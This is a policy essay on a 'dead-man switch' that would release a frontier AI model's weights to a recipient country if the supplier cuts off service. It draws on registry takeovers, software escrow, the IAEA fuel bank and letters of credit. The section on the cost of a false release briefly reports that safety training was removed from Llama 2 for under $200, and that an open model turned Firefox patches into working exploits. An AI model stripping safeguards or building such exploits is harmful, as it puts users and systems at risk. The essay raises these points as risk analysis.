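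The recipient could still block the service at its own border and claim to have lost it. In response, the supplier could offer working accounts in a neutral country, where the recipient's staff could use the model and independent testers could confirm it was available. Hospitals in the recipient's country would gain little from those accounts, but the offer would show that the supplier had not cut the recipient off.

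## Who should decide that access has really been cut?

An offer of accounts in a neutral country should keep the weights locked only if the accounts work, so somebody has to check that they do. The custodians are an awkward choice because the parties picked them to keep a secret, not to settle a dispute between governments. Some older arrangements also hand over an asset or a function when a service stops, and they leave the decision to people as different as an on-call manager, the head of an international agency and a bank's document examiner.

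### Failed domain registries

A registry is the company that manages an internet ending such as .wed. It keeps the master list of names with that ending and runs the servers that direct traffic to them, so its failure could take all those websites offline. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, has contracts with three emergency operators, in Canada, China and Britain. According to ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator*, one of them can temporarily take over a registry that is at risk of failing.

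The current registry agreement, which ICANN (2026) approved in March, sets how much downtime permits a takeover. ICANN contacts the registry once downtime reaches a tenth of that amount.

| Function | First contact | Takeover permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Directing traffic to names | 24 minutes in a week | 4 hours in a week |
| Signatures that show those directions are genuine | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
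| Registering and changing names | 2 h 24 min | 24 hours |
| Looking up who registered a name | 2 h 24 min | 24 hours |

Problems with a registry's backup deposits can also permit a takeover. ICANN measures downtime with probes around the world and counts a function as down when at least 51 per cent of them cannot use it. The agreement forbids registries from treating the probes better than other users, but ICANN's test registrations carry a fixed identification number, 9997, so a dishonest registry could easily recognise them.

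Under the agreement, ICANN "may" appoint an emergency operator once a limit is reached, but the transfer is not automatic. In the process manual that ICANN (2019) attached to its operators' contracts, an on-call Event Director provides the "human decision check". The director puts an operator on alert, for example after an hour without traffic directions, and then decides whether to declare an emergency. Once an emergency is declared, the operator has four hours to prepare a working copy of the registry's traffic directions. The director then orders the takeover or calls it off, depending on which would do less harm. The alert and the wait for that order should each normally last at most 24 hours.

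The first takeover of a registry with outside customers came on 8 December 2017. ICANN (2017) announced that the look-up service for .wed had failed and that Nominet, the British operator, was stepping in. But *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?* (Murphy, 2017) cites sources who said that somebody had switched the service off on purpose to reach the 24-hour limit. The registry's owner, Atgron, had lost the company that ran its systems, and the look-up service was the function that the roughly 40 registered names needed least. ICANN knew in advance. Like Hovnanian's default, this was a staged trigger, although it was meant to protect customers. The current agreement lets a registry request a takeover directly.

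ICANN has also declined to act when it could have. Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* records that the look-up service for .gdn exceeded the 24-hour downtime limit in both March and April 2021, and that a year later it was down for about 36 hours. ICANN sent breach notices and left the registry in charge. That may have been sensible, but customers who wanted a takeover had no right to one. A recipient relying on a clause that says the decision-maker "may" act would have little assurance of action.

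In 2024, the company that ran the systems for .nowruz ended its contract with the registry and switched off functions one by one. There was no technical fault. According to Domain Incite's *Five gTLDs at risk as registry goes AWOL*, ICANN apparently noticed on a Friday that downtime had passed the limit, called the registry that day and sent a breach notice the following Monday. ICANN (2024) announced the takeover on 3 July. The rules did not require ICANN to establish why the service had stopped.

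Permanent decisions took much longer. ICANN's *Termination of the Registry Agreement for .nowruz* (2024) ended the contract on 21 December. Domain Incite reports that Atgron fought termination through mediation and arbitration, and did not lose its contract for .wed until October 2020. Nominet kept the .wed names working for the three years before that. A registry that recovers during an emergency can regain control of its top-level domain if it pays the costs, so it is reasonable for ICANN to act after four hours.

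### Software escrow

A business that depends on a supplier's program can ask the supplier to place the source code, which programmers need to maintain the program, in escrow. According to SCL's *Investing in business continuity*, the usual condition for release is that the supplier is unwilling or unable to provide maintenance and support.

Law Insider, a database of contracts, has several examples of the standard procedure. The customer asks the escrow agent to release the code, and the agent notifies the supplier, which has ten business days to object. The agent hands over the code unless the supplier objects, in which case the agent keeps it until the two sides agree, a dispute procedure ends or a court orders release. Other contracts allow five business days or thirty calendar days for objections.

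The supplier can object without giving evidence. In a version used by Iron Mountain, a storage company, the supplier only has to state on its letterhead that the release condition has not occurred or that it has fixed the problem. This works well if the supplier has gone bankrupt and nobody is left to sign. But an AI company acting on its government's orders would still have managers and lawyers, and a single letter could keep the weights locked throughout an arbitration. Few disputes of this kind seem to have reached a published judgment, so it is hard to say how often suppliers object in bad faith.

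A right to object is still worth having in a dead-man switch because it lets an honest supplier whose signing machine has broken say so before anyone publishes a key share. But the objection should prompt an inspection, not stop the countdown by itself.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for reactor fuel, at a plant in Kazakhstan. The reserve is meant to reassure countries that depend on foreign fuel. The agency's board approved it in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions (Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*).

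A country must meet five criteria set out by the IAEA. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant, and the country must be unable to get uranium from the market, another state or any other source. The agency must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material, its board must not be considering any safeguards issue involving the country, and the country must have a comprehensive inspection agreement in place. The Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed. The country then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking.

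An earlier draft of the criteria covered only disruptions unrelated to "technical or commercial considerations", and the Director General was to judge which disruptions qualified. Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the agency, doubted in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009) that this was possible, because the agency does not know the commercial terms of fuel contracts. Those contracts typically leave such judgments to three arbitrators, who can take months or years. The present criteria avoid part of the problem, because "exceptional circumstances" is a broader test and the Director General can check whether anyone else will sell the fuel. A separate reserve in Russia was approved for disruptions unrelated to technical or commercial reasons. There, too, the Director General can act without board approval for each case, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

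Nobody has tested how quickly the Director General would decide, or how well the office would resist pressure. The plant in Kazakhstan said that no country had requested the uranium (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). When the board approved the bank, John Ritch, the head of an industry association, said nobody had explained why governments that had denied a country fuel would then supply it through the agency (World Nuclear News, *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*). Storing the uranium in advance partly answers this objection, and depositing the weights would do the same. But the governments that cut off supply might also sit on the agency's board. Whoever decides about weights should not depend on the supplier's government for a job or a budget.

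### Standby letters of credit

A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a customer's creditor if the creditor presents certain documents. A signed statement that the customer has failed to perform may be enough. The bank checks whether the documents match the terms of the letter, not whether the statement is true. Under US law, it has at most seven business days to check, and if it does not report a defect in time, it generally has to pay. The customer can sue afterwards to recover the money.

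A court can stop payment in cases of serious fraud, but fraud is hard to prove quickly. In 1979, after the Iranian revolution, a subsidiary of the American telephone company AT&T asked a federal court in New York to stop its bank from paying about $30 million under such a letter. The court refused, partly because the company had not shown that Iran's demand was fraudulent. That November, President Carter froze Iranian government assets, and Treasury rules let American companies put disputed sums into blocked accounts instead of paying Iran. The letter of credit had protected Iran from the company's attempt to stop payment, but not from intervention by the US government.

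An access guarantee could include payments made before any dispute is settled, because a court can order money to be returned. The supplier could open a letter of credit that pays the recipient a fixed sum for each day without service, starting on the fourth day, when the testers sign a report that service has stopped. The money would help pay for a fallback model and make delay expensive for the supplier. If the recipient turned out to have caused the loss of service, it would have to repay the money. The bank should be outside the supplier's country, although a US freeze could still obstruct a payment in dollars.

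### Speed and the cost of a mistake

| Arrangement | Who decides | Time before handover | If the decision stalls | Can a mistake be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry takeover | ICANN's on-call director | Hours to days | The failing registry stays in charge | Yes, the registry can return |
| Software escrow | An arbitrator or court, if the supplier objects | About two weeks without an objection, possibly years with one | The code stays locked | Hardly, because the customer has seen the code |
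| Fuel bank | The IAEA's Director General | No deadline in the criteria | The uranium stays in storage | Partly, because later deliveries can stop |
| Letter of credit | The bank, from documents alone | Up to seven business days | The bank generally has to pay | Usually, by suing for the money |

The two fast arrangements can be fast because their mistakes are mostly reversible. A mistake with AI weights could be permanent, but deciding slowly to avoid one would give people more time to obstruct the decision.

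Having people decide whether access has really been cut would prevent most false releases. In the earlier illustration, an accident outlasts a thirty-day deadline about 0.004 times a year, which gives an automatic switch roughly an 8 per cent chance of a false release over 20 years. If a panel recognised 19 out of 20 such accidents, the chance would fall to about 0.4 per cent.

But the supplier can obstruct a panel, and the automatic switch was meant to prevent such obstruction. The supplier's government could, for instance, deny panel members visas or threaten them with sanctions. A compromise is to let the countdown run automatically and give people only the power to stop it.

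### Five stages before release

Silence would start this process but would not release anything by itself. The days are illustrative and count from the last day the custodians had proof of service.

| Day | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm | The custodians telephone the supplier and compare the testers' reports |
| 3 | Notice | They write to the supplier, the recipient and both governments, and the supplier has five days to explain and hand over records |
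| 8 | Inspection | Inspectors whom both sides approved in advance examine the supplier's systems and the network |
| 21 | Hearing | A panel hears both sides for up to five days, with no adjournments |
| 28 | Vote | The panel decides whether to stop the release |
| 30 | Release | The custodians publish their shares unless the panel has stopped them |

Proof of service at any stage ends the process and resets the timer. The panel has five members. Each side chooses one, and both sides agree on three neutral members when they sign the guarantee. Every member has a named substitute. Appointing the panel in advance avoids weeks of argument about who should sit on it.

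To stop the release, three panel members must sign a message called a hold. As with a heartbeat, the custodians can check the signatures without judging the dispute. The panel can issue a hold at any stage, and it stops the countdown for seven days. The panel can renew it while the reason lasts, within any limit in the contract, such as the 30 days allowed for a recall.

The panel could justify a hold only by finding that service continues, that inspectors have confirmed damage and seen repairs under way, or that the contract excludes the loss, as it would if the recipient's own regulator had banned the model. It would weigh the records and test results already described. Like the swap committee that ruled on Russia's missed payment, it would not need to establish a motive.

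The guarantee should require the supplier to admit inspectors within 48 hours. ICANN normally has to give a registry ten days' notice of a site visit during an audit, and the same notice here would use up a third of the thirty-day deadline. The supplier could reasonably refuse inspectors access to its weights, since they need to see only damaged equipment, account settings and records of who changed them.

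Under this timetable, the suspension of Fable 5 would have ended before a hearing began. Day 21 would have been 3 July 2026, and service started to return on 1 July.

### Who gains from a deadlock

If all five members vote on whether to allow a release, one side will have at least three votes, whatever the default. The default matters when members are missing. Suppose two neutral members and their substitutes are absent. If the supplier's and recipient's appointees vote for their own sides, the remaining neutral member can bring either side to only two votes, one short of a majority of the five.

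| Rule | Result of the deadlock | Who gains from causing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay locked unless three members approve release | Locked | The supplier |
| Custodians release the weights unless three members sign a hold | Released | The recipient |

A rule about missing measurements can have the same effect. Under the ICANN agreement, tests of traffic directions count as inconclusive if fewer than 20 probes are working, and no fault is recorded against the registry. If a guarantee copied this rule, a supplier could stop the countdown by disabling enough testers.

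The choice of default depends partly on how common cutoffs are. The earlier rates were 0.1 cutoffs and 0.004 thirty-day accidents a year. If the panel deadlocks in a fifth of each, keeping the weights locked by default would leave the recipient without its remedy in 0.02 cutoffs a year. Releasing them by default would cause 0.0008 false releases a year, or about a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one in 20 years. Releasing by default would therefore prevent 25 missed triggers for every false release it caused, so it is the better rule unless one false release does more than 25 times as much harm as one missed trigger.

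If cutoffs happen only once a century, the ratio falls from 25 to 2.5. Two close allies might then prefer to keep the weights locked after a deadlock. But their guarantee would have much the same weakness as software escrow, because a supplier could keep the weights locked by preventing a decision. A recipient with good reason to distrust its supplier should insist that a deadlock release the weights.

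That default gives the recipient a reason to obstruct the panel, such as by keeping inspectors out of its network centres or detaining a neutral member at the airport. The contract should therefore stop the countdown while the recipient refuses access or prevents a member from voting. If the supplier refuses access, the countdown should continue. The inspectors can report which side turned them away, but it may be impossible to prove who sent an anonymous threat to a panel member. Appointing substitute members who live in different countries would make such threats less effective.

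Requiring three signatures for a hold is a better choice than requiring four, because a false release is permanent. If a hold needed four, the recipient's appointee and one neutral member could let a release go ahead even if the other three objected.

### An outage and a cutoff

Suppose an earthquake breaks an island country's only internet cable in March 2027. In September, a different supplier's government secretly orders it to stop serving another recipient, and the supplier blames a software fault.

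| Day | Broken cable | Secret order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March: last proof of service | 1 September: last proof of service |
| 1 | 2 March: the supplier reports that traffic to the island has stopped | 2 September: the supplier says it is investigating a fault |
| 3 | 4 March: notice goes out, and the cable company confirms a break | 4 September: notice goes out |
| 8 | 9 March: inspectors verify the break and the repair work, and the panel signs a hold | 9 September: the supplier has sent no records and turns inspectors away |
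| 21 | 22 March: no hearing, because the countdown has stopped | 22 September: the hearing begins without the supplier |
| 28 | 29 March: the hold is still in force | 29 September: the panel votes |
| 30 | 31 March: the weights stay locked | 1 October: the custodians publish their shares |

In the first case, the panel renews its hold every week. A repair ship finishes on 8 April, 38 days after the break, which is how long Tonga's repair took. Heartbeats resume that day and the timer resets. A purely automatic switch would have released the weights on 31 March, although the supplier had done nothing wrong.

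In the second case, testers report that neighbouring countries still have service. Two neutral members and their substitutes withdraw after the supplier's government threatens to freeze their bank accounts. The supplier's appointee signs a hold, but the recipient's appointee and the remaining neutral member refuse. The hold has only one of the three signatures it needs, so the release goes ahead. If the default had been to keep the weights locked, the same threats would have prevented the release.

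A supplier with a genuine software fault could also lose its weights if it turned inspectors away. But after first refusing, it would have three weeks to let them in, and it could ask the panel for a hold as soon as they had confirmed the fault and the repair work.

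## Can the damage of a mistaken release be limited, and is the switch worth having?

Inspections and a panel make a false release less likely but cannot rule one out. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a release would do, which depends on what the custodians hand over.

### What a false release costs

While a supplier hosts a model, it can watch for misuse, block accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer loses all these powers over a copy that somebody else holds. If criminals found a new jailbreak a week after a false release, the supplier could fix its own service but not the recipient's copy.

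Safeguards trained into the model offer little protection. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI retrained its open gpt-oss models as an attacker might and reported that they still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But researchers cannot yet reliably test how well such protections would hold.

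A false release also gives thieves a second copy of the weights to target, which the recipient would have to guard for years. The harm is much smaller if the recipient keeps the weights to itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, from opportunists. Sophisticated adversaries can often get a similar capability through theft, distillation or a foreign model. Opportunists mostly depend on what is easy to obtain, so a public leak would help them far more than a release to one government.

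The supplier's commercial loss also depends on whether the weights leak. If the recipient keeps them private, the supplier loses that country's fees for as long as the released model is good enough. If they leak, any hosting company could sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it.

### How the cost falls as open models catch up

A leaked model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released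 four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

The estimate covers only cyber capability. The gap may also stop shrinking, since AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Barry later estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The gap is shorter for general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models.

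A false release of a model no better than GLM-5.3 would add little to what attackers can do, because open models can already do serious damage. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Such an attack needs only one click from the victim.

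Commey gives a formula for this effect. Suppose a release would give an adversary a capability worth q, and that the adversary would otherwise have the same chance of finding a substitute in every month. If λ is the rate at which such adversaries find substitutes, the release still adds this much on average after time t:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries need about 12.6 months on average, while the middle of AISI's range is 5.5 months. Treating AISI's figure as an average waiting time is crude, because an adversary also needs chips to run an open model, but the comparison shows how much the answer depends on the pace of open models.

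| Time after the model's launch | Added capability if a substitute takes 12.6 months | Added capability if a substitute takes 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% of q | 34% of q |
| 12 months | 39% of q | 11% of q |
| 24 months | 15% of q | 1% of q |

Commey's model also includes a separate one-time harm from a release, because nobody can recall the copies. That harm does not shrink with time in the same way. Each of the four release policies the model compares came out best under some assumptions, so the model does not show that release or restriction is better in general.

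As open models catch up with the supplier's, a false release becomes more tolerable, but the switch also becomes less useful. A recipient that can download a model nearly as good loses less in a cutoff, so it gains less from the supplier's weights.

### Remedies short of plain weights

The custodians do not have to respond to every silence by handing over a complete frontier model.

| Remedy | How far the parties can undo it | What the recipient gets |
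|---|---|---|
| Money | Almost fully, by repayment | Help with the cost of a substitute |
| Reserved computing capacity | Fully for the future, by returning the machines | Machines for a fallback model, but no new model |
| Older or smaller model | Not at all, but less is at stake | A working model below the frontier |
| Weights in sealed hardware | Mostly, if the hardware resists attack | The current model on particular chips |
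| Plain weights | Not at all | The current model on any suitable machine |

The supplier could pay an independent data-centre company in advance to keep machines available. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $140,000 a month. A whole country would need many such groups, but a hundred would cost only about $14 million a month. The data-centre company should be outside the supplier's jurisdiction, so that one order could not stop both the model and the machines.

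Depositing an older model is a remedy of limited use. If the supplier always deposited a model six months behind its best, the recipient could probably download an open model that was better at general tasks and about as good at cyber defence. The deposit would mainly help organisations that had built their software around the deposited model.

A smaller model trained to imitate the current one, a process called distillation, might be more useful because it would be newer and need fewer chips. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that leading American laboratories sell distillation rights to American developers of open models. A guarantee could give the recipient similar rights in advance. The recipient would then already have its own model when a cutoff came, and nothing would need to be released.

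### Ending a release with sealed hardware

In the basic design, the recipient opens the inner layer of encryption with its own private key and can then copy the weights freely. Chip-bound decryption instead uses keys built into particular chips. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes how this could work for commercial models. The chip's secure processor first proves its identity with a certificate that traces back to the manufacturer. The licensing server then encrypts the model's key so that only that processor can open it, and the processor decrypts the weights without saving a readable copy to disk. A thief who moved the encrypted file to another machine could not open it.

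The release ends if the chips need licences that run out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that each allow a set amount of computing, after which the chip stops or slows down until its operator gets another. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), such licences could work without an internet connection.

For example, the custodians could issue licences that each let a chip do as much work as it could do in 30 days at full speed. If the supplier restored service, the custodians would stop renewing the licences, and the released model would soon stop running. Nobody would have to prove that the recipient had deleted its copy. But a recipient that ran its chips at a tenth of full speed could make each licence last 300 days. A licence that expired on a fixed date would prevent this, provided the chip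 had a clock that its owner could not turn back.

The supplier would also need to know which chips the recipient planned to use. Some chips would fail over the years and the recipient would buy others, so each new deposit would need an up-to-date list of them.

### Whether the seal would hold

The recipient would own the chips and could spend years trying to open them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think chip-bound encryption is unlikely to withstand physical attacks unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that existing commercial designs typically assume lower stakes and that the rush to sell new chips leads manufacturers to compromise on security testing.

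An attacker may need to break only one device to steal a model. This weakens Aarne and Petrie's proposed check on finished chips, which is to test about one in 1,000 in great detail. If 1,000 chips had a hidden flaw, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them, but the chance would fall to 0.1 per cent if only one chip had the flaw.

A seal that only shows tampering afterwards is also too weak to protect model weights, because the thief would already have them. The enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before an attacker could reach its keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends this stronger type of enclosure wherever a chip must obey limits on its future use. Security experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance, as something the field still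 has to develop.

Developers could build another layer of protection into the model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes models that guess almost at random unless the user supplies an access key. This would help if a thief copied the weights but not the key, but an attacker who broke into a working chip might find both.

Scher and Thiergart also describe splitting a model between two data centres, so that neither can produce an answer alone. A neutral country could run one small but essential part while the recipient ran the rest, and could end the release by stopping its part. This relies less on sealed chips, but the recipient might train a replacement for the neutral country's part from its inputs and outputs. Every answer would also depend on a working connection to the neutral country.

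### Who could end the release

A power to end the release would bring back the fear that led the recipient to ask for a switch, because a supplier that controlled the licences could cut off the online service and then refuse to renew them. If the recipient controlled the licences instead, it could keep the model forever.

The custodians are a better choice, but their renewals could fail too. A licence that expires unless renewed is itself a dead-man switch, which turns the model off when renewals stop. A government that could not stop the custodians from releasing the weights might still stop them from sending renewals a month later.

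Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the processor that controls another bloc's chips, deliberate flaws in the licensing system might let the first bloc restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They suggest giving each chip two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if the two disagree. That would make secret tampering harder, but either bloc could still stop the chip by making its own processor disagree.

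A longer licence would be a reasonable compromise. On release, the custodians could issue one that lasts 90 days and cannot be cancelled early. Nobody could then end the recipient's access during that period by withholding a message, and the supplier would know that a mistaken release should end within 90 days. Renewals would continue unless testers confirmed that normal service had been back for 30 days.

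### When to release

The custodians, or the panel that can stop them, have to compare two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that a cutoff caused the silence, Lf the loss from a false release and Lm the loss from a missed trigger. Releasing the weights has an expected loss of (1 − P) × Lf. Keeping them locked has an expected loss of P × Lm. Release is the better choice only if

P > Lf / (Lf + Lm)

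Suppose a false release of plain weights would cost $20 billion and a missed trigger would cost $1 billion. The required probability is 20 / 21, or about 95 per cent. With sealed hardware that works, a false release might cost only $0.5 billion, for preparation and a few weeks of unnecessary use. The required probability falls to 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33 per cent.

These figures are invented, and the result for sealed hardware depends heavily on how secure the hardware is. If the recipient had a 10 per cent chance of extracting the weights, the expected loss from a false release would rise by $2 billion.

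| Remedy | Lf | Lm | Required probability of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily payments | $0.01bn | $0.1bn | 9% |
| Sealed hardware that never fails | $0.5bn | $1bn | 33% |
| Sealed hardware with a 10% chance of extraction | $2.5bn | $1bn | 71% |
| Plain weights | $20bn | $1bn | 95% |

Lm is smaller for payments because money replaces only part of what the recipient has lost. For every remedy, Lm should be the loss minus any harm that a justified release would cause. If a model is so dangerous that releasing it would do more harm than good even after a real cutoff, no probability that the cutoff is real is high enough to justify release.

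At the outage and cutoff rates used earlier, the chance that a silence is a cutoff is about 49 per cent after three days, 91 per cent after 14 days and 96 per cent after 30. Payments could therefore begin within three days, and so could access through sealed hardware that never fails. If the hardware had a 10 per cent chance of failing, three days would be too soon but 14 would be enough. Plain weights would have to wait for about 30 days. A single deadline for every remedy would therefore either delay reversible help for too long or release the weights too soon.

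The parties should agree on Lf and Lm when they sign the guarantee, because during a dispute the supplier would have a strong incentive to exaggerate Lf, and the recipient to exaggerate Lm.

### The case for the switch

A switch makes a cutoff less useful as a threat. Suppose a government threatens to withdraw a model unless the recipient drops a tax on foreign technology companies. If the recipient will have the weights after 30 days, it only has to hold out for a month. The switch weakens the threat only if both sides expect enough custodians to publish their shares despite an order not to. It would do little to deter an order like the one in June if Leicht is right that officials never seriously considered that order's effect abroad.

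Another argument for the switch is that nobody has to find the courage to order a release. Under an ordinary contract, a minister or arbitrator who ordered a release after a breach would be openly defying a powerful government, and could always find a reason to wait another week. With a switch, waiting leads to release. Five custodians still have to publish their shares, and some may lose their nerve, but carrying out an instruction that both sides signed years earlier takes less courage than making a new accusation.

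Satellite navigation shows what can happen when promises are not credible. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its system and China built another, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. A credible guarantee might prevent similar duplication in AI. However, a switch would give a recipient a single model that slowly became obsolete, whereas Europe can operate and improve Galileo.

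### The case against the switch

Suppliers and their governments will probably refuse to agree to the switch. A supplier would be risking its most valuable asset, and its government would be giving up control of a technology with military uses. The EU's request in Washington for a much weaker promise failed. Supporters can point out that a country giving up its own frontier programme would be offering something valuable in return, and that a supplier might accept sealed hardware or a smaller model. Those options make refusal less certain, but the likelihood of refusal is still a nearly decisive objection to a switch that would release the plain weights of a current American model.

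Deposited models would also become outdated, because the supplier would have no reason to deposit anything new after a cutoff. If open models stayed about three months behind in general capability and six to seven months behind in cyber capability, a free model would match the released one within about half a year. The recipient would still need help most during those months, while it moved its hospitals and offices to something else. That need justifies a temporary remedy, such as a 90-day licence on sealed hardware, but is a poor argument for handing over the weights permanently.

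A war or a large cyberattack might also trigger the switch by stopping the heartbeat, scattering the panel and keeping inspectors away from the damage. The custodians might then release a frontier model just as hostile states were looking for one, and an enemy might see the release as deliberate military aid. The contract could freeze the countdown during an armed conflict, but then the recipient would lose its protection when it might need it most. The contract could instead allow only payments and reserved computing capacity during a conflict, which would reduce the danger but would not give the recipient the model.

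### Alternatives to a switch

A country can protect itself in other ways, none of which can cause a false release.

| Option | What a foreign government could still stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights stored at home | Future models and new chips | The model is some months behind, especially on cyber |
| Several suppliers | Every supplier under its authority | One order can cover several companies |
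| Negotiated assurances | All access | The promise depends on the government that might break it |
| Multinational partnership | Supplies of chips | It needs years and far more computing power |
| Dead-man switch | The release, if it can stop enough custodians | A mistaken release may be permanent |

The strongest alternative to the switch is to store open weights, which can also serve as the fallback during a silence. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the machines to run such models for government and essential services would cost between tens and low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise countries to store the weights themselves, because a government can shut down a hosted service as easily as the original supplier's. Reports in July suggested that the US government was considering limits on access to Chinese open models, so a country that waited for a crisis might be unable to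 download them.

The quality of the stored model matters most for cyber defence. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack mentioned earlier in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven.

For organisations that need reliable access, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably subject to different governments, and one open model as a fallback. Two American suppliers would protect a hospital against a technical fault at one company but not against a broad American export-control order. An American and a Chinese supplier would be more politically independent of each other, but some governments would not trust one of them with sensitive data.

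Governments could also negotiate rules for any restriction. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. Such rules might have avoided the sudden worldwide loss of service in June, although they would not physically prevent a cutoff. They are also much easier for a supplier's government to accept than the release of a model.

The most ambitious alternative is for several countries to build a model together. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that would share chips, energy, researchers and data. Members would have assured access to the partnership's models and a say in how they were trained. But Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' operating AI computing power, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods of training across distant data centres work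 for the largest models. A country that had promised not to build a frontier model in return for guaranteed access would break that promise by joining.

These alternatives also affect when a switch should release plain weights. In the earlier example, a missed trigger cost $1 billion. If a stored open model could do 80 per cent of the work, the loss would fall to $0.2 billion, and the probability of a cutoff needed to justify release would rise from 95 to 99 per cent. Thirty days of silence would no longer be enough by itself, because the probability of a cutoff after that long was only 96 per cent.

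A panel that recognised 19 out of 20 accidents could raise that probability to 99.8 per cent if cutoffs happened once every ten years. Between close allies, with one cutoff in a century, the probability would reach only about 98 per cent. Those allies would do better to keep plain weights out of the switch and let it trigger only payments, extra computing capacity or access through sealed hardware.
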